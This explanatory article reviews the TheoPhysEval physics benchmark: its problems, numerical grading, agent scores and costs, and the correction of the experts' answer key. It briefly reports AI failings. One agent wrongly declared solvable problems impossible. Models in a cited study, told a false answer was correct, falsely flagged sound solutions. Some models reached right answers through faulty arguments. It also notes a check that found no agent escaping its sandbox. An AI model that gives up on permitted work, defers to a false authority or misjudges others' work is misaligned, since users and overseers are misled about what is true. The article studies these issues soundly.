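Player 1 can do better by bluffing, which means firing at their own hole. If the players start in random holes and player 2 can't tell when a strike has landed on player 1, the game can be solved by hand. Player 1 should open by bluffing a third of the time and otherwise fire at one of the other two holes at random. If player 2 survives, the strike is equally likely to have been a bluff or a real shot that missed. Player 2 should then fire at the struck hole a third of the time and at the remaining hole two thirds of the time.

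Neither side can improve on this. Against that reply, an honest opening shot wins immediately half the time. It also wins a third of the remaining cases, when player 2 fires at the wrong hole, for a total of two thirds. A bluff wins whenever player 2 falls for it, also two thirds of the time, because player 1 then knows from the wasted shot where to fire. If player 1 bluffs a third of the time, player 2 wins a third of the games whether they fire at the struck hole or the remaining one. So player 1 wins two thirds of the games.

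A mathematician who knows no physics could solve this puzzle in an afternoon. It meets the condition that the answer be hard to look up, but calling it research-level physics would be a stretch. Every agent solved it on both tracks.

### Four problems that build one program

At the other extreme, the four electronic structure problems, 6a to 6d, together require the solver to write a program that calculates how electrons arrange themselves in a crystal, using little more than Python's general-purpose numerical libraries. Tracking every electron's effect on every other is infeasible, so the program uses density functional theory, which involves the simpler task of finding the overall density of electrons. The program guesses a density, works out the forces that density would produce, calculates how electrons would move under those forces, and repeats the cycle until the density stops changing.

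Problem 6a applies this to single atoms of boron and magnesium. The instructions warn that several natural ways of putting the equation on a grid give believable energies that are badly wrong, and that the errors can grow as the grid becomes finer. Agents must therefore test their program on a one-electron atom, whose energies have an exact formula, before they use it on anything larger.

In 6b the agent simplifies the atoms. The inner electrons hardly take part in chemical bonding but require a lot of computation, so physicists replace them and the nucleus with a smoother effective force called a pseudopotential. It must act on the outer electrons as the real atom would. The instructions specify a 1991 recipe and its settings, including the radius inside which the replacement applies.

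In Problem 6c, the agent rewrites each pseudopotential in a form that makes calculations on crystals much faster. This step can create a "ghost state", an energy level that the original atom doesn't have. A ghost state can ruin a later calculation even if every test on the single atom looks fine. The agent has to determine whether either element has a ghost state, and it isn't allowed to adjust the settings to make one disappear.

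Finally, 6d puts the atoms into a crystal of magnesium and boron. The program represents the electrons as combinations of waves and solves for them at 512 points on a grid of possible wave directions and lengths. One graded result is the number of energy bands that cross the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. If any band crosses it, the calculation describes a metal.

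The four answer sheets have about 100 values to fill in, some graded to a millionth of the unit. The basic physics equations date from 1965. A working physicist would normally install an existing package and have the crystal calculation running the same day. They would write such a program from scratch only as a way to learn how it works.

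## How answers were turned into numbers and graded

Many calculations in theoretical physics end in a formula, and a computer can't grade a formula by comparing it letter by letter with an answer key. In the microbe problem, the chance of detecting the species with $\theta=1$ is $V/(1+V)$, which can also be written as $1-1/(1+V)$. Notation varies too, since that problem writes the noise strength as $\sqrt{\sigma}$ where many textbooks write $\sigma$, so two solvers who agree could still submit formulas that look different.

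Chandra and colleagues considered two ways around this. One was to have a language model rewrite the agent's formula in standard notation, then run an algebra program to test whether it equals the reference answer. The other was to put numbers into the question so that the answer would also be a number. They chose the second because using a language model as a judge would add errors.

Some evidence supports their worry. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had language models check written solutions to physics questions for mistakes. In one experiment they gave seven models a false answer and told them it was known to be correct. This raised the rate at which the models reported errors in sound solutions by 58 percentage points on average. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

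Judging whether two formulas agree is easier than checking an argument, but a model judge could do the most harm when the reference answer is wrong, as several of TheoPhysEval's were at first. A script that compares two numbers only reports a mismatch, which a physicist can investigate, whereas a model might produce a convincing but false reason for the wrong grade.

The team gave values for the quantities in a question and asked for the numerical result, a method the rest of this section calls numerical conversion. They also gave values for irrelevant quantities, presumably to avoid revealing which quantities belong in the formula.

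### Axions in a dielectric

The team's example of a conversion is problem 8a, which concerns axions, hypothetical low-mass particles that may make up dark matter and can turn into photons. In the original version, solvers had to find how fast axions do this by scattering off the electrons in an ordinary solid, at zero temperature and with no external electric field. They had to give a formula containing the solid's dielectric function $\varepsilon$, which describes how the solid responds to electric fields, and consider both slow axions and axions moving close to the speed of light.

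The team then added a simple model of the solid:

$$-\,\mathrm{Im}\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon_L(\omega,q)}=\frac{\pi\omega_p}{2}\,\delta(\omega-\omega_p).$$

The left side measures how readily the solid absorbs an energy $\omega$ and a momentum $q$. A peak in this quantity marks a plasmon, a collective oscillation of the solid's electrons (Kozaczuk and Lin, 2020, *Plasmon production from dark matter scattering*). The delta function on the right is an infinitely narrow peak, so this model solid can absorb energy only in amounts of exactly $\omega_p$.

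The team set $\omega_p$ to 16.6 electronvolts (eV), the refractive index $n$ to 1.5, the axion's speed $v_a$ to a thousandth of the speed of light, and the coupling $g$ between axions and photons to $10^{-10}$ per GeV. Agents had to give the conversion rates for axions of mass 25 eV and 15 eV.

The 15 eV axion can't convert, so the rate is zero. Conversion would have to create both a plasmon and a photon, and the plasmon alone requires 16.6 eV. The axion's motion adds less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt, and a solid at zero temperature has no thermal energy to make up the difference. *Dynamic solar Primakoff process* (2023) uses the same energy balance for the reverse process, in which photons inside the Sun turn into axions.

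The 25 eV axion has 8.4 eV left over for the photon. The rate below is an independent calculation, not the team's reference answer.

The rate depends on how well the photon's magnetic field lines up with the plasmon's electric field. If the axion were at rest, the photon and the plasmon would fly off in exactly opposite directions. The plasmon's electric field points along its direction of travel and the photon's magnetic field points across it, so the two fields would be at right angles and the rate would be zero. A moving axion spoils this alignment slightly, and the rate grows as the square of its speed. Adding up all directions for the photon gives, in units where $\hbar=c=1$,

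$$\Gamma=\frac{g^2\,n\,m_a v_a^2\,\omega_p\,(m_a-\omega_p)}{12\pi}\qquad\text{for } m_a>\omega_p .$$

For the 25 eV axion, this rate is about $1.4\times10^{-42}$ eV, so a typical axion would last about a billion times the present age of the universe before converting. Putting 15 eV into the same formula without checking the energy would give a negative rate. The 15 eV case therefore tests whether the solver checks that the formula applies, which asking for the formula alone might not have done.

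The zero comes from the simplified model, though. Silicon's plasmon has an energy of 16.6 eV, but Kozaczuk and Lin (Lin also contributed to TheoPhysEval) find the real peak is about 4 eV wide. Real silicon can therefore absorb energies somewhat below 15 eV, and a 15 eV axion could occasionally convert in it.

The conversion also left half of the original question ungraded. The final prompt still includes an instruction to consider fast axions, but the team grades only the rate for slow ones. All five agents passed with web access, and all but DeepSeek passed without it.

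### A near-horizon geometry with k = 3

Problem 11a uses a stranger substitution. Near the horizon of some black holes, spacetime takes the form of a product of two two-dimensional surfaces of constant curvature. One surface includes time and has size $L$, and the other is purely spatial, such as the surface of a ball, and has size $R$. The labels $k$ and $\tilde k$ give the signs of the two curvatures: $+1$ for positive, 0 for flat and $-1$ for negative.

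The prompt supplies the known equations for $k=-1$ and $\tilde k=+1$. Two of them relate the sizes to $V$, the potential energy of the scalar fields, and to $V_{\rm BH}$, which represents the effect of the black hole's charges:

$$V-\frac{2}{R^2}+\frac{V_{\rm BH}}{R^4}=0,\qquad -\frac{2}{L^2}=V-\frac{V_{\rm BH}}{R^4}.$$

The agent has to extend the equations to the other combinations. The terms $2/R^2$ and $-2/L^2$ are the curvatures of the two surfaces, so the general version replaces them with $2\tilde k/R^2$ and $2k/L^2$:

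$$V-\frac{2\tilde k}{R^2}+\frac{V_{\rm BH}}{R^4}=0,\qquad \frac{2k}{L^2}=V-\frac{V_{\rm BH}}{R^4}.$$

Eliminating $V_{\rm BH}$ gives a simpler relation, $k/L^2=V-\tilde k/R^2$.

The prompt then sets $V=3/4$ and $V_{\rm BH}=1$ and asks for $L$ and $R$ when both surfaces have positive curvature. With $x=1/R^2$, the first general equation becomes $x^2-2\tilde k x+3/4=0$, so

$$x=\tilde k\pm\sqrt{\tilde k^2-\tfrac34}.$$

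A physicist would naturally take $k=\tilde k=1$. Then $x$ is $1/2$ or $3/2$, but $3/2$ makes $L^2$ negative, so $x=1/2$. This gives $R=\sqrt2$ and $1/L^2=3/4-1/2=1/4$, so $L=2$.

But the prompt sets $k=3$ and $\tilde k=2$, although it earlier limited both to $-1$, 0 and $+1$. With these values, the smaller root is $x=2-\sqrt{13}/2\approx0.1972$, so $R\approx2.252$. The simpler relation gives $3/L^2=3/4-2x\approx0.3556$, so $L\approx2.905$. The larger root again makes $L^2$ negative.

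| | $k=\tilde k=1$ | $k=3$, $\tilde k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/R^2$ | 0.5 | 0.1972 |
| $R$ | $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ | 2.252 |
| $L$ | 2 | 2.905 |

Chandra and colleagues don't explain these values. The most likely reason is that someone could guess 2 and $\sqrt2$ but not 2.905 and 2.252. The odd values also expose mistakes that the natural ones would hide. A solver who swapped $k$ and $\tilde k$ in the equations would still get the right answer at $k=\tilde k=1$, but at $k=3$ and $\tilde k=2$ would get an $R$ of about 2.80.

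The algebra works for these values because a label of 2 only rescales the surface. A sphere with $\tilde k=2$ and size $R$ is an ordinary sphere of radius $R/\sqrt2$. A careful solver might still have objected that the prompt contradicts itself, or gone back to $k=1$ without saying so. All five agents passed on both tracks, so that doesn't seem to have happened.

### What a number leaves untested

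Numerical conversion can also make a problem easier. Problem 3a concerns a simulated fluid under steady shear, which heats it. The simulation holds the temperature steady with an artificial friction, and the contributor wanted a formula for how part of that friction, $\alpha$, changes with time. From the equations in the prompt, one can show that

$$\ddot\alpha+6\alpha\dot\alpha+4\alpha^3=0,$$

where each dot means a rate of change. The solution that starts from $\alpha=C_0$ and $\dot\alpha=C_1$ is

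$$\alpha(t)=\frac{C_0+bt}{1+2C_0t+bt^2},\qquad b=C_1+2C_0^2 .$$

The team asked for the value at $t=2$ with $C_0=0.75$ and $C_1=0.25$, which is $7/19$, or about 0.368. The original problem was an exercise in algebra, but a short program can solve the converted one by stepping the equation forward in time, without finding the formula. That may be fine for a physicist who only needs the number, but the formula shows more, such as how the friction dies away at late times.

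In problem 9b, most of the requested work has no effect on the grade. The agent must derive two general relations between coefficients that describe how particles scatter, check them in three cases and write a one-page derivation. The team grades a single number. The prompt already states the condition behind both relations, and for the chosen case they reduce to

$$c_0-4c_1+10c_2-20c_3=0,\qquad \alpha_0-3\alpha_1+9\alpha_2-27\alpha_3=0 .$$

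With the given values for the other coefficients, $c_3=3.25$ and $\alpha_3=26/27$. The graded answer combines both results into one number, $108c_3+67\alpha_3\approx415.52$. An agent could still get this number without doing the general derivation. Every agent passed this problem on both tracks, as they did 3a.

Packing can also make a problem harder. In the vortex problem, 1c, the solver calculates three areas, adds the first to 100,000 times the second and a million times the third, and divides the sum by the square of the distance $d$ between the vortices. The prompt specifies one decimal place, so a correct answer requires the third area to better than a ten-millionth of $d^2$.

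### What counts as a pass

Each agent gets a 1 or a 0 for each problem on each track, with no partial credit. For example, Opus failed the problem about a series for π because it was wrong about how fast the new series converges, one of three results it had to report.

The accuracy required varies enormously:

| Problem | Quantity | Accuracy stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4a to 4c | Properties of particles on a lattice | About 1% |
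| 1e | Positions of two orbiting charges | $10^{-4}$ per coordinate |
| 6d | Total energy of a crystal | $5\times10^{-4}$ hartree |
| 10a | Share of energy crossing an interface | $10^{-6}$ |
| 5e | Energies of 18 interacting spins | $10^{-8}$ |
| 9d | Values of a two-loop scattering calculation | $5\times10^{-11}$ |

Much of this variation comes from the methods available. The lattice problems involve too many configurations to add up one by one, so physicists usually sample them at random. Cutting the sampling error by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many samples. A system of 18 spins has only 262,144 basic states, so a computer can solve it almost exactly and there is no reason to accept a rough answer.

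Requiring high accuracy also rules out lucky guesses, but this doesn't work for some simple answers. The answer to problem 8b, for example, is a whole number, the count of independent mathematical structures in a description of a particle made of four quarks. It can't have been very easy to guess, since DeepSeek and GLM got it wrong on both tracks.

For the four electronic structure problems, each agent fills in answer sheets with fixed labels and may not add, remove or rename a line. Band counts must match exactly, and the verdict on a ghost state must be "YES" or "NO". The agent must also provide working code, a written report and convergence tests. The team doesn't grade the convergence tests, which are mainly meant to make the agent find its own mistakes before it fills in the sheet.

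Rigid answer formats make automatic grading simple, but an agent can get the physics right and still fail because of formatting. In problem 1d, the agent must give three time values in attoseconds after the keyword "ZEROES", in a set order and with four decimal places. Chandra and colleagues describe no case in which an agent failed a problem only because of its formatting.

### Questions with more than one right answer

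A numerical answer is a fair test only if every correct solution gives the same number. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two prompts, 9a and 11d, left some conventions open. The team then widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

In Problem 9a, the agent has to derive a new series for π from a dispersion relation, a formula that rebuilds a function from the places where it jumps. The relation contains a whole number $N$, which sets how many correction terms are subtracted to improve convergence. The prompt doesn't specify $N$, although the error after ten terms depends on it. The key now includes the answers for $N=1$ and $N=2$, and the team advises anyone who repeats the test to check other choices by hand. The question as printed in the paper also leaves unclear whether the 4 at the front of the original series counts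 as one of its first ten terms.

Problem 11d, on wormholes in string theory, asks for two lengths in an abstract space of field values and the ratio of the wormhole's action to its charge. The second length is the critical one that decides whether the wormhole is free of singularities. The prompt doesn't fix the scale for these lengths, so two correct solvers could report different values, as if one used miles and the other kilometres. Asking for the ratio of the two lengths would have avoided this, because a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor. The prompt also doesn't specify how to normalise the charge or what values some of the fields take far from the wormhole.

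Marking a correct answer wrong for making a choice the question left open would be worse than changing the key after seeing the answers, although such a change looks suspicious. Even with the wider key, three of the five agents failed 11d on both tracks. Changing the key matters most for Astra, the only agent to pass 9a. If neither 9a nor 11d counted as solved, Astra would score 47 out of 50 with web access instead of 49, and Opus 45 instead of 46.

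Problem 1b could not be converted to a numerical answer. It shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, and more than one equation can fit. Agents had to give an equation, or output 0 if none existed. The team would have passed any equation whose solution matched the curve well by eye, but no agent found one that came close.

Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may have gone unnoticed. They found the two known ones through the agents' answers, so an ambiguity that every agent resolved the same way would be hard to spot.

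### Right numbers from wrong arguments

TheoPhysEval's grading can't detect when a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues provide the best available evidence of how often this happens on physics questions. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

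The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained a false step. That is about one in six, which sounds bad for final-answer grading. Most of the errors did no damage, however:

| Kind of error in a solution with the right answer | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned line of thought, or corrected later | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| A slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't change the answer | 7 |
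| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 |

In the last two cases, the model got the right answer by luck. Part of one question, about a mute on a violin's bridge, was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the resonance's amplitude, not its frequency. The other question was how many values in a list are below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

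A faulty argument has an even chance of getting an "up or down" question right and a fair chance of getting a small count right, but it is much less likely to produce both 2.905 and 2.252. Most of TheoPhysEval's answers are long decimals or sets of several numbers, so faulty arguments should reach the right answer less often there than on Humanity's Last Exam. They are more likely to do so on 8b, where the answer is a whole number, and on problems where an error cancels out, as a misread noise term does in the microbe problem.

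Estimates can be higher for other kinds of reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, compared with a corresponding share of 22% for Yeadon and colleagues. But *GRACE* can count a step as unfaithful because the model used a fact it remembered instead of the text, which needn't be a mistake in physics.

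Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well as the final answer. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't say how often, and they describe no systematic grading of the agents' working. They also don't provide full derivations that a reader could compare with Astra's. They suggest that anyone who wants a detailed solution get one from a language model that solved the problem.

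## How the agents were run and what they scored

Chandra and colleagues ran each of the five agents once on each of the 50 problems in each of the two tracks, for a total of 500 graded attempts. They used Harbor, a framework for evaluating agents. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, also uses Harbor. The framework places an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, and controls which tools the agent can use there.

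### Machines, limits and harnesses

Each task ran on two virtual processors with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of storage, which is less than most laptops have. This is plenty for many of the problems, but some require careful use of memory. Problem 5e asks for the lowest energies of 18 interacting spins. There are 48,620 ways to have half of the spins pointing up and half down, and a full table of how each arrangement connects to every other would take about 19 GB. Nearly all the entries are zero, so an agent can fit the problem into memory by storing only the nonzero ones. Every agent solved 5e with web access, and all but DeepSeek solved it without.

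An attempt could last up to eight hours, or 20 hours in total for the four linked electronic structure problems. An attempt that ran longer counted as no answer. DeepSeek ran over the limit when it had no web access on 11e, a problem about measuring the energy of a distant astrophysical event. The team did not limit tokens or cost, and set every model to its highest reasoning effort.

Astra ran in Codex, Opus in Claude Code and Gemini in Google's Antigravity, each a harness from the model's own maker. The two open-weight models ran in other companies' harnesses, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. The team says that other pairings might do better, so these two models' scores are a somewhat less reliable guide to their ability.

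On the isolated track, the sandbox's only internet connection was to the model's provider, which the agent needed in order to run. The team also used a program to check the records of the agents' actions, and it found no case of an agent escaping the sandbox.

To save time and money, the team ran each agent only once per track. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. One run can't show whether an agent solves a problem every time or only half the time.

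### Scores

These are the scores after contributors had corrected the errors in their own solutions:

| Agent | Harness | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Codex | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) |
| Opus | Claude Code | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) |

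With web access, Astra solved every problem that any of the five agents solved on either track.

A recount of the published grades shows that all five agents solved ten of the 50 problems on both tracks, including the rare microbe, the game with three holes and the near-horizon geometry with $k=3$. These ten do not help rank the agents. Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM failed another eight on both tracks, but at least one of Astra and Opus solved each of them. These eight include the black string, the wormholes, the pair of vortices and two of the three lattice problems. No agent solved problem 1b. The three weaker agents had mixed results on the remaining 31.

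The scores are high compared with those on CritPt. According to Hugging Face, the best CritPt score in May 2026 was 30.6%, by GPT-5.5 Pro. Even GLM scored higher than that on TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues call for someone to investigate the discrepancy, though faults in the older tests probably explain much of it.

### What the runs cost

The team calculated costs by multiplying each agent's token count by the provider's public prices. With web access, Astra cost USD 116.28 for all 50 problems, or about USD 2.33 per problem.

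| Agent | Cost with web access (USD) | Per problem | Per solved problem | Tokens written (millions) | Cost without web access (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 116.28 | 2.33 | 2.37 | 0.92 | 95.20 |
| Opus | 240.43 | 4.81 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 275.46 |
| Gemini | 95.01 | 1.90 | 2.79 | 5.76 | 90.48 |
| DeepSeek | 37.42 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 23.02 | 36.23 |
| GLM | 311.71 | 6.23 | 14.84 | 9.69 | 371.46 |

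GLM's cost figures are notional because the team paid USD 180 for a subscription that covered both tracks. On that basis, the final runs of all five agents cost about USD 1,170 in total.

Astra's tokens are expensive, but it used very few of them. DeepSeek used 25 times as many and solved 22 fewer problems. On the black string problem, DeepSeek used about 152 million tokens with web access, nearly 300 times as many as Astra, and got the wrong answer. That attempt cost USD 6.38, against USD 1.78 for Astra. Astra's costs ranged from under 50 cents for several short problems to USD 10.30 for the vortex problem.

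DeepSeek seems to cost the least per solved problem, but 23 of its 50 answers were wrong, and someone with a real research question wouldn't know which ones. If a typical problem takes an expert about a day, paying an expert to check a doubtful answer costs far more than the difference between 75 cents and two or three dollars.

### How much the differences mean

With 50 problems and one run, a score of 98% is only a rough estimate of how often Astra would succeed on other problems like these. The usual textbook margin of error breaks down this close to 100%. It would give a range of 94% to 102%. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that stays within bounds. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ problems, it runs between

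$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.98$ and $n=50$, the range is 89.5% to 99.6%. (This and the other statistics below are independent calculations from the published grades.) So the result fits an agent that fails one such problem in ten, and it also fits one that fails one in 200.

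Opus solved 46 problems, which gives a range of 81% to 97% that overlaps a good deal with Astra's. Because both agents took the same test, it is more informative to compare them on the problems where their results differed. With web access, they differed on three problems (1c, 7a and 9a), and Astra solved all three. If the agents were equally good, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (two-sided sign test, $p=0.25$), so this is very weak evidence that Astra is better. Without web access, each agent solved three problems that the other missed.

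Opus clearly outperformed Gemini. With web access, Opus solved 12 problems that Gemini failed, and Gemini solved none that Opus failed. Two equally good agents would produce a split this lopsided about once in 2,000 comparisons. The order below Opus is again uncertain. Gemini beat DeepSeek on 11 problems and lost on four ($p\approx0.12$), and DeepSeek and GLM swapped places without web access.

All of these calculations assume that the problems are independent, but they aren't. The clearest example is GLM's sign error in the electronic structure chain, which made it fail all four problems with web access and lowered its score by eight percentage points. GLM solved all four without web access. Excluding the chain, it solved 21 of the other 46 problems with web access and 22 without, so its apparent advantage offline nearly disappears. The error was also expensive, because the last problem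 in the chain, 6d, took 248 million tokens with web access, which at list prices is more than a fifth of GLM's bill for the whole track.

Some of the problems are related, and for Astra this mostly widens the interval. If the set is counted as about 41 separate starting points instead of 50 problems, with one miss, the lower end of the range drops from 89.5% to 87%. Intervals of this kind don't account for the larger worry that the next problem a physicist brings may not resemble the ones in the set.

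### What went wrong

Astra failed three problems without web access that it had solved with web access: 1a, on disturbances in a fluid flowing over a plate; 1d, on an electric charge acted on by the field it produced earlier; and 7g, on whether two quantum field theories are equivalent. It wrongly rejected two of the three as impossible. Chandra and colleagues don't name the two, but 7g was very likely one of them, since Astra used only 88,000 tokens on it, compared with more than a million with web access.

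Web access seems unlikely to have helped Astra with 7g. The prompt describes both theories in full as networks, and the agent has to work out whether permitted changes can turn one into the other and, if so, the fewest changes needed. Astra solved two problems of the same type, 7e and 7f, without web access. DeepSeek solved 7g without web access but failed it with web access. Astra's failure looks more like giving up too soon than lacking knowledge, and another run might well have gone differently.

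Wrongly claiming that a problem is impossible is a bad mistake, but it is probably less harmful in practice than giving a wrong number, because a physicist who reads the claim can object and ask the agent to try again. The test allowed no second message, and both mistakes scored zero.

Opus missed four problems with web access, and apart from 1b they went wrong in quite different ways:

- **1c, the vortices.** Opus read the 2024 paper on which the problem is based and used the starting conditions given there. The prompt specified different ones. Without web access, Opus followed the prompt and got the right answer.
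- **7a, a long calculation in quantum field theory.** Opus repeatedly hit the limit on how much it could write and never produced a valid answer. Without web access, it finished and was right.
- **9a, the series for π.** Opus drew the same wrong conclusion about convergence on both tracks.

Without web access, Opus again failed 9a and 1b, along with two problems it had solved before: 7d, where it made a small mistake in setting up a differential equation, and 5b, which is about phase transitions. Of the 49 problems that at least one agent solved, Opus missed only 9a both times. Its other failures among these seem like ones a second attempt would often fix.

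The writing limit may have affected GLM as well. With web access, GLM wrote 512,000 tokens, to the nearest thousand, on each of three problems (7a, 9d and 11c), while reading very little. That is four times 128,000, and Opus's 640,000 tokens on 7a is five times 128,000. Both models ran in Claude Code. Although the team chose not to limit tokens, the most likely explanation is a cap of 128,000 tokens on a single reply, which the models kept reaching before they had finished thinking. GLM failed all three problems but solved 11c without web access, so the cap probably caused it to fail at least that one.

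Chandra and colleagues say that some of the errors by the three weaker agents would have been obvious to a human expert. On 11f, the problem about waves near a black-hole-like object, GLM wrongly claimed on both tracks that the problem was equivalent to a different one. On the black string problem, Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM all calculated the lengths of curves when they had no web access, although the problem needs the areas of surfaces. With web access, Gemini and GLM instead used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which was also wrong.

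That second mistake resembles Opus's on the vortices. In both cases the agent found the right paper but copied a detail that the contributor had deliberately changed in the problem. Contributors made most of the problems by altering published calculations, so an agent with web access could easily make this mistake, though Astra seems to have avoided it every time.

### Have the models memorised the literature?

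On average, the agents scored almost as well without web access as with it. Chandra and colleagues find this remarkable, because many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers. They conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce key formulas without looking them up.

The average hides a lot of movement, as a count of the problems on which each agent's result changed shows:

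| Agent | Solved only with web access | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 3 | 0 |
| Opus | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 |
| GLM | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The two totals nearly cancel, so web access raised the average score by only about one percentage point, a difference the team says is well within the statistical uncertainty. With this many changes in both directions, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. That range rules out a very large benefit from web access, but it doesn't show that there is none.

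The gap can also be small when an agent hasn't memorised any papers. Some prompts contain everything the solver needs. Nearly all of the ten problems that every agent solved on both tracks are like this, so they can't be used to tell whether an agent remembers the literature. An agent may also derive a formula from general principles. And a weak agent may fail even with the paper, which leaves its score unchanged, as happened with Gemini and GLM on the black string problem.

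The electronic structure problems don't reveal much about memory either, because the team supplied the main papers in a folder on both tracks. The folder held the 1965 paper with the basic equations, the 1991 recipe for pseudopotentials and the standard criteria for detecting ghost states, so an agent could read them without web access. GLM's results on these four problems, which account for most of its higher score on the isolated track, are therefore a poor basis for any conclusion about memory.

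Problem 11f is a much better test. The prompt refers to a solution "of Bena et al." from 2016 and sets $k=1$, $m=0$, $n=3$ and a ratio $\kappa=2.9$. It doesn't give the geometry or define the letters, and even a good physicist couldn't work out from general principles which solution the values of $k$, $m$ and $n$ refer to. The agent has to reconstruct the geometry, set up the equation for a wave travelling through it and find the two lowest frequencies.

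Astra and Opus both solved 11f without web access. This is hard to explain unless they had learned the geometry and its labels in training, either from the original paper or from later work that repeats them. DeepSeek may have remembered them too. It solved the problem with web access and failed without it, but its mistake was choosing the wrong set of solutions to the differential equations, a step that comes after recalling the geometry. Gemini produced no answer without web access, so its result is little evidence either way.

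Outside the electronic structure chain, two other prompts name a specific paper. The vortex problem, 1c, links to the 2024 study of particles in a rotating flow, and 7b, on radiation at very low frequencies, cites a section of a 2016 paper. Both prompts also write out many of the equations, so they depend less on recall than 11f does. Taking the three together:

| Agents | Solved with web access | Solved without |
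|---|---|---|
| Astra and Opus | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the claim about memory is well founded for the two strongest models and much less so for the others. The weaker agents' work on the black string also suggests this, because they calculated lengths, and an agent that remembered the five-dimensional paper would have known to calculate areas.

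Web access does seem to have helped on some problems. Four agents solved 1a with it, but only Opus solved it without. The expected method is a three-dimensional simulation of the flow, which is demanding on two processors. An agent with web access could at least compare its result with published work on similar flows. Four agents also solved 7d with web access, and only Astra solved it without. That problem asks which of the theories that meet a condition has the largest value of a certain quantity, so a list of known theories would be useful. However, these are the two most extreme cases out of 50, and a few problems would show such a pattern by chance.

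Problem 5a, on a system of fermions in one dimension, shows that an agent can sometimes solve a problem without looking up the relevant paper. The team expected solvers to use a construction from a May 2026 paper by Singam, Jones and Prakash (Prakash is also one of the contributors). The paper appeared only about four months before the models came out, which may have been too late for their training. Yet Astra, Opus and Gemini all solved 5a without web access. They may have known the construction from earlier work or worked out the answer themselves.

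## How the experts' answer key was corrected

Astra initially scored in the "late eighties" per cent, with Opus close behind, according to Raju, whom Tabarrok quotes. Kagan-Kans reports that the team investigated the apparent mistakes by giving Astra the human-written solutions and asking it to find where it had gone wrong. Astra found no mistakes in its answers and instead pointed to errors in the solutions. Raju says the other models also kept to their answers, though Astra did so most. The team went back to the contributors, who in several cases found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. Astra's score rose to 98% as they revised their answers.

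Chandra and colleagues give a shorter account of the same events. They had first marked Astra wrong on "several additional problems" besides 1b, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. They attribute the corrections to closer examination and consultation with the experts, while Raju gives the models more credit.

The team worded its question to Astra as if Astra were wrong, which makes the reply more impressive. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, a false answer presented as correct had misled the models, but Astra kept its answer.

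The contributors used Astra's objections to decide where to look for mistakes, but they had to find the mistakes in their own work before they revised anything. Tabarrok therefore goes a little too far when he concludes that the AI's answers became the ground truth for testing the experts.

### How many answers changed

Raju writes of "multiple instances" and Chandra and colleagues of "several" problems. Judging by the first score, the number was probably five. Each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points, so a score in the high eighties was most likely 88%, or 44 problems, which also fits Kagan-Kans's figure of "nearly 90%". Raising the score from 44 to 49 takes five more problems.

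The count of five wrong expert solutions is an inference, and the true number could be smaller. The team also changed the key to accept more answers to problems 9a and 11d, which left conventions open. If Astra had failed both under the original key, only three of the five gains came from experts' mistakes. The first score may also come from an earlier run, in which Astra could have failed a problem that it later solved.

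The one contributor known to have made such a mistake is Andreas Karch. He works on holography, so his problem was probably one of the five under that theme. Karch told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his old papers a day to look for missed errors, and that it has something to say about nearly all of them. (Having something to say is not the same as finding an error, of course.)

The contributors had at most 17 days for the rechecking. Raju's account of the first scores includes Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, and the team submitted its paper on 9 October.

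The corrected answers have some support from outside OpenAI. Opus also reached the corrected answer at least once on each problem where an expert's solution changed, except possibly 9a.

### Errors that rechecking can't find

In effect, the team treated an answer as correct if the expert and the agent agreed on it, and asked the expert to look again if they didn't. There are four possible cases:

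| Expert's answer | Agent's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | They match, and the agent passes. |
| Right | Wrong | They differ, and the expert rechecks. The agent fails, unless it talks the expert out of the right answer. |
| Wrong | Right | They differ, and the expert rechecks. The agent passes if the expert finds the mistake. |
| Wrong | Wrong | If they differ, the expert rechecks. If they match, the agent passes and nobody looks again. |

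This procedure could only raise Astra's score, because only its failed answers were rechecked. The other agents could lose points if they had made the same mistake as the expert, since their answers would not match the corrected key.

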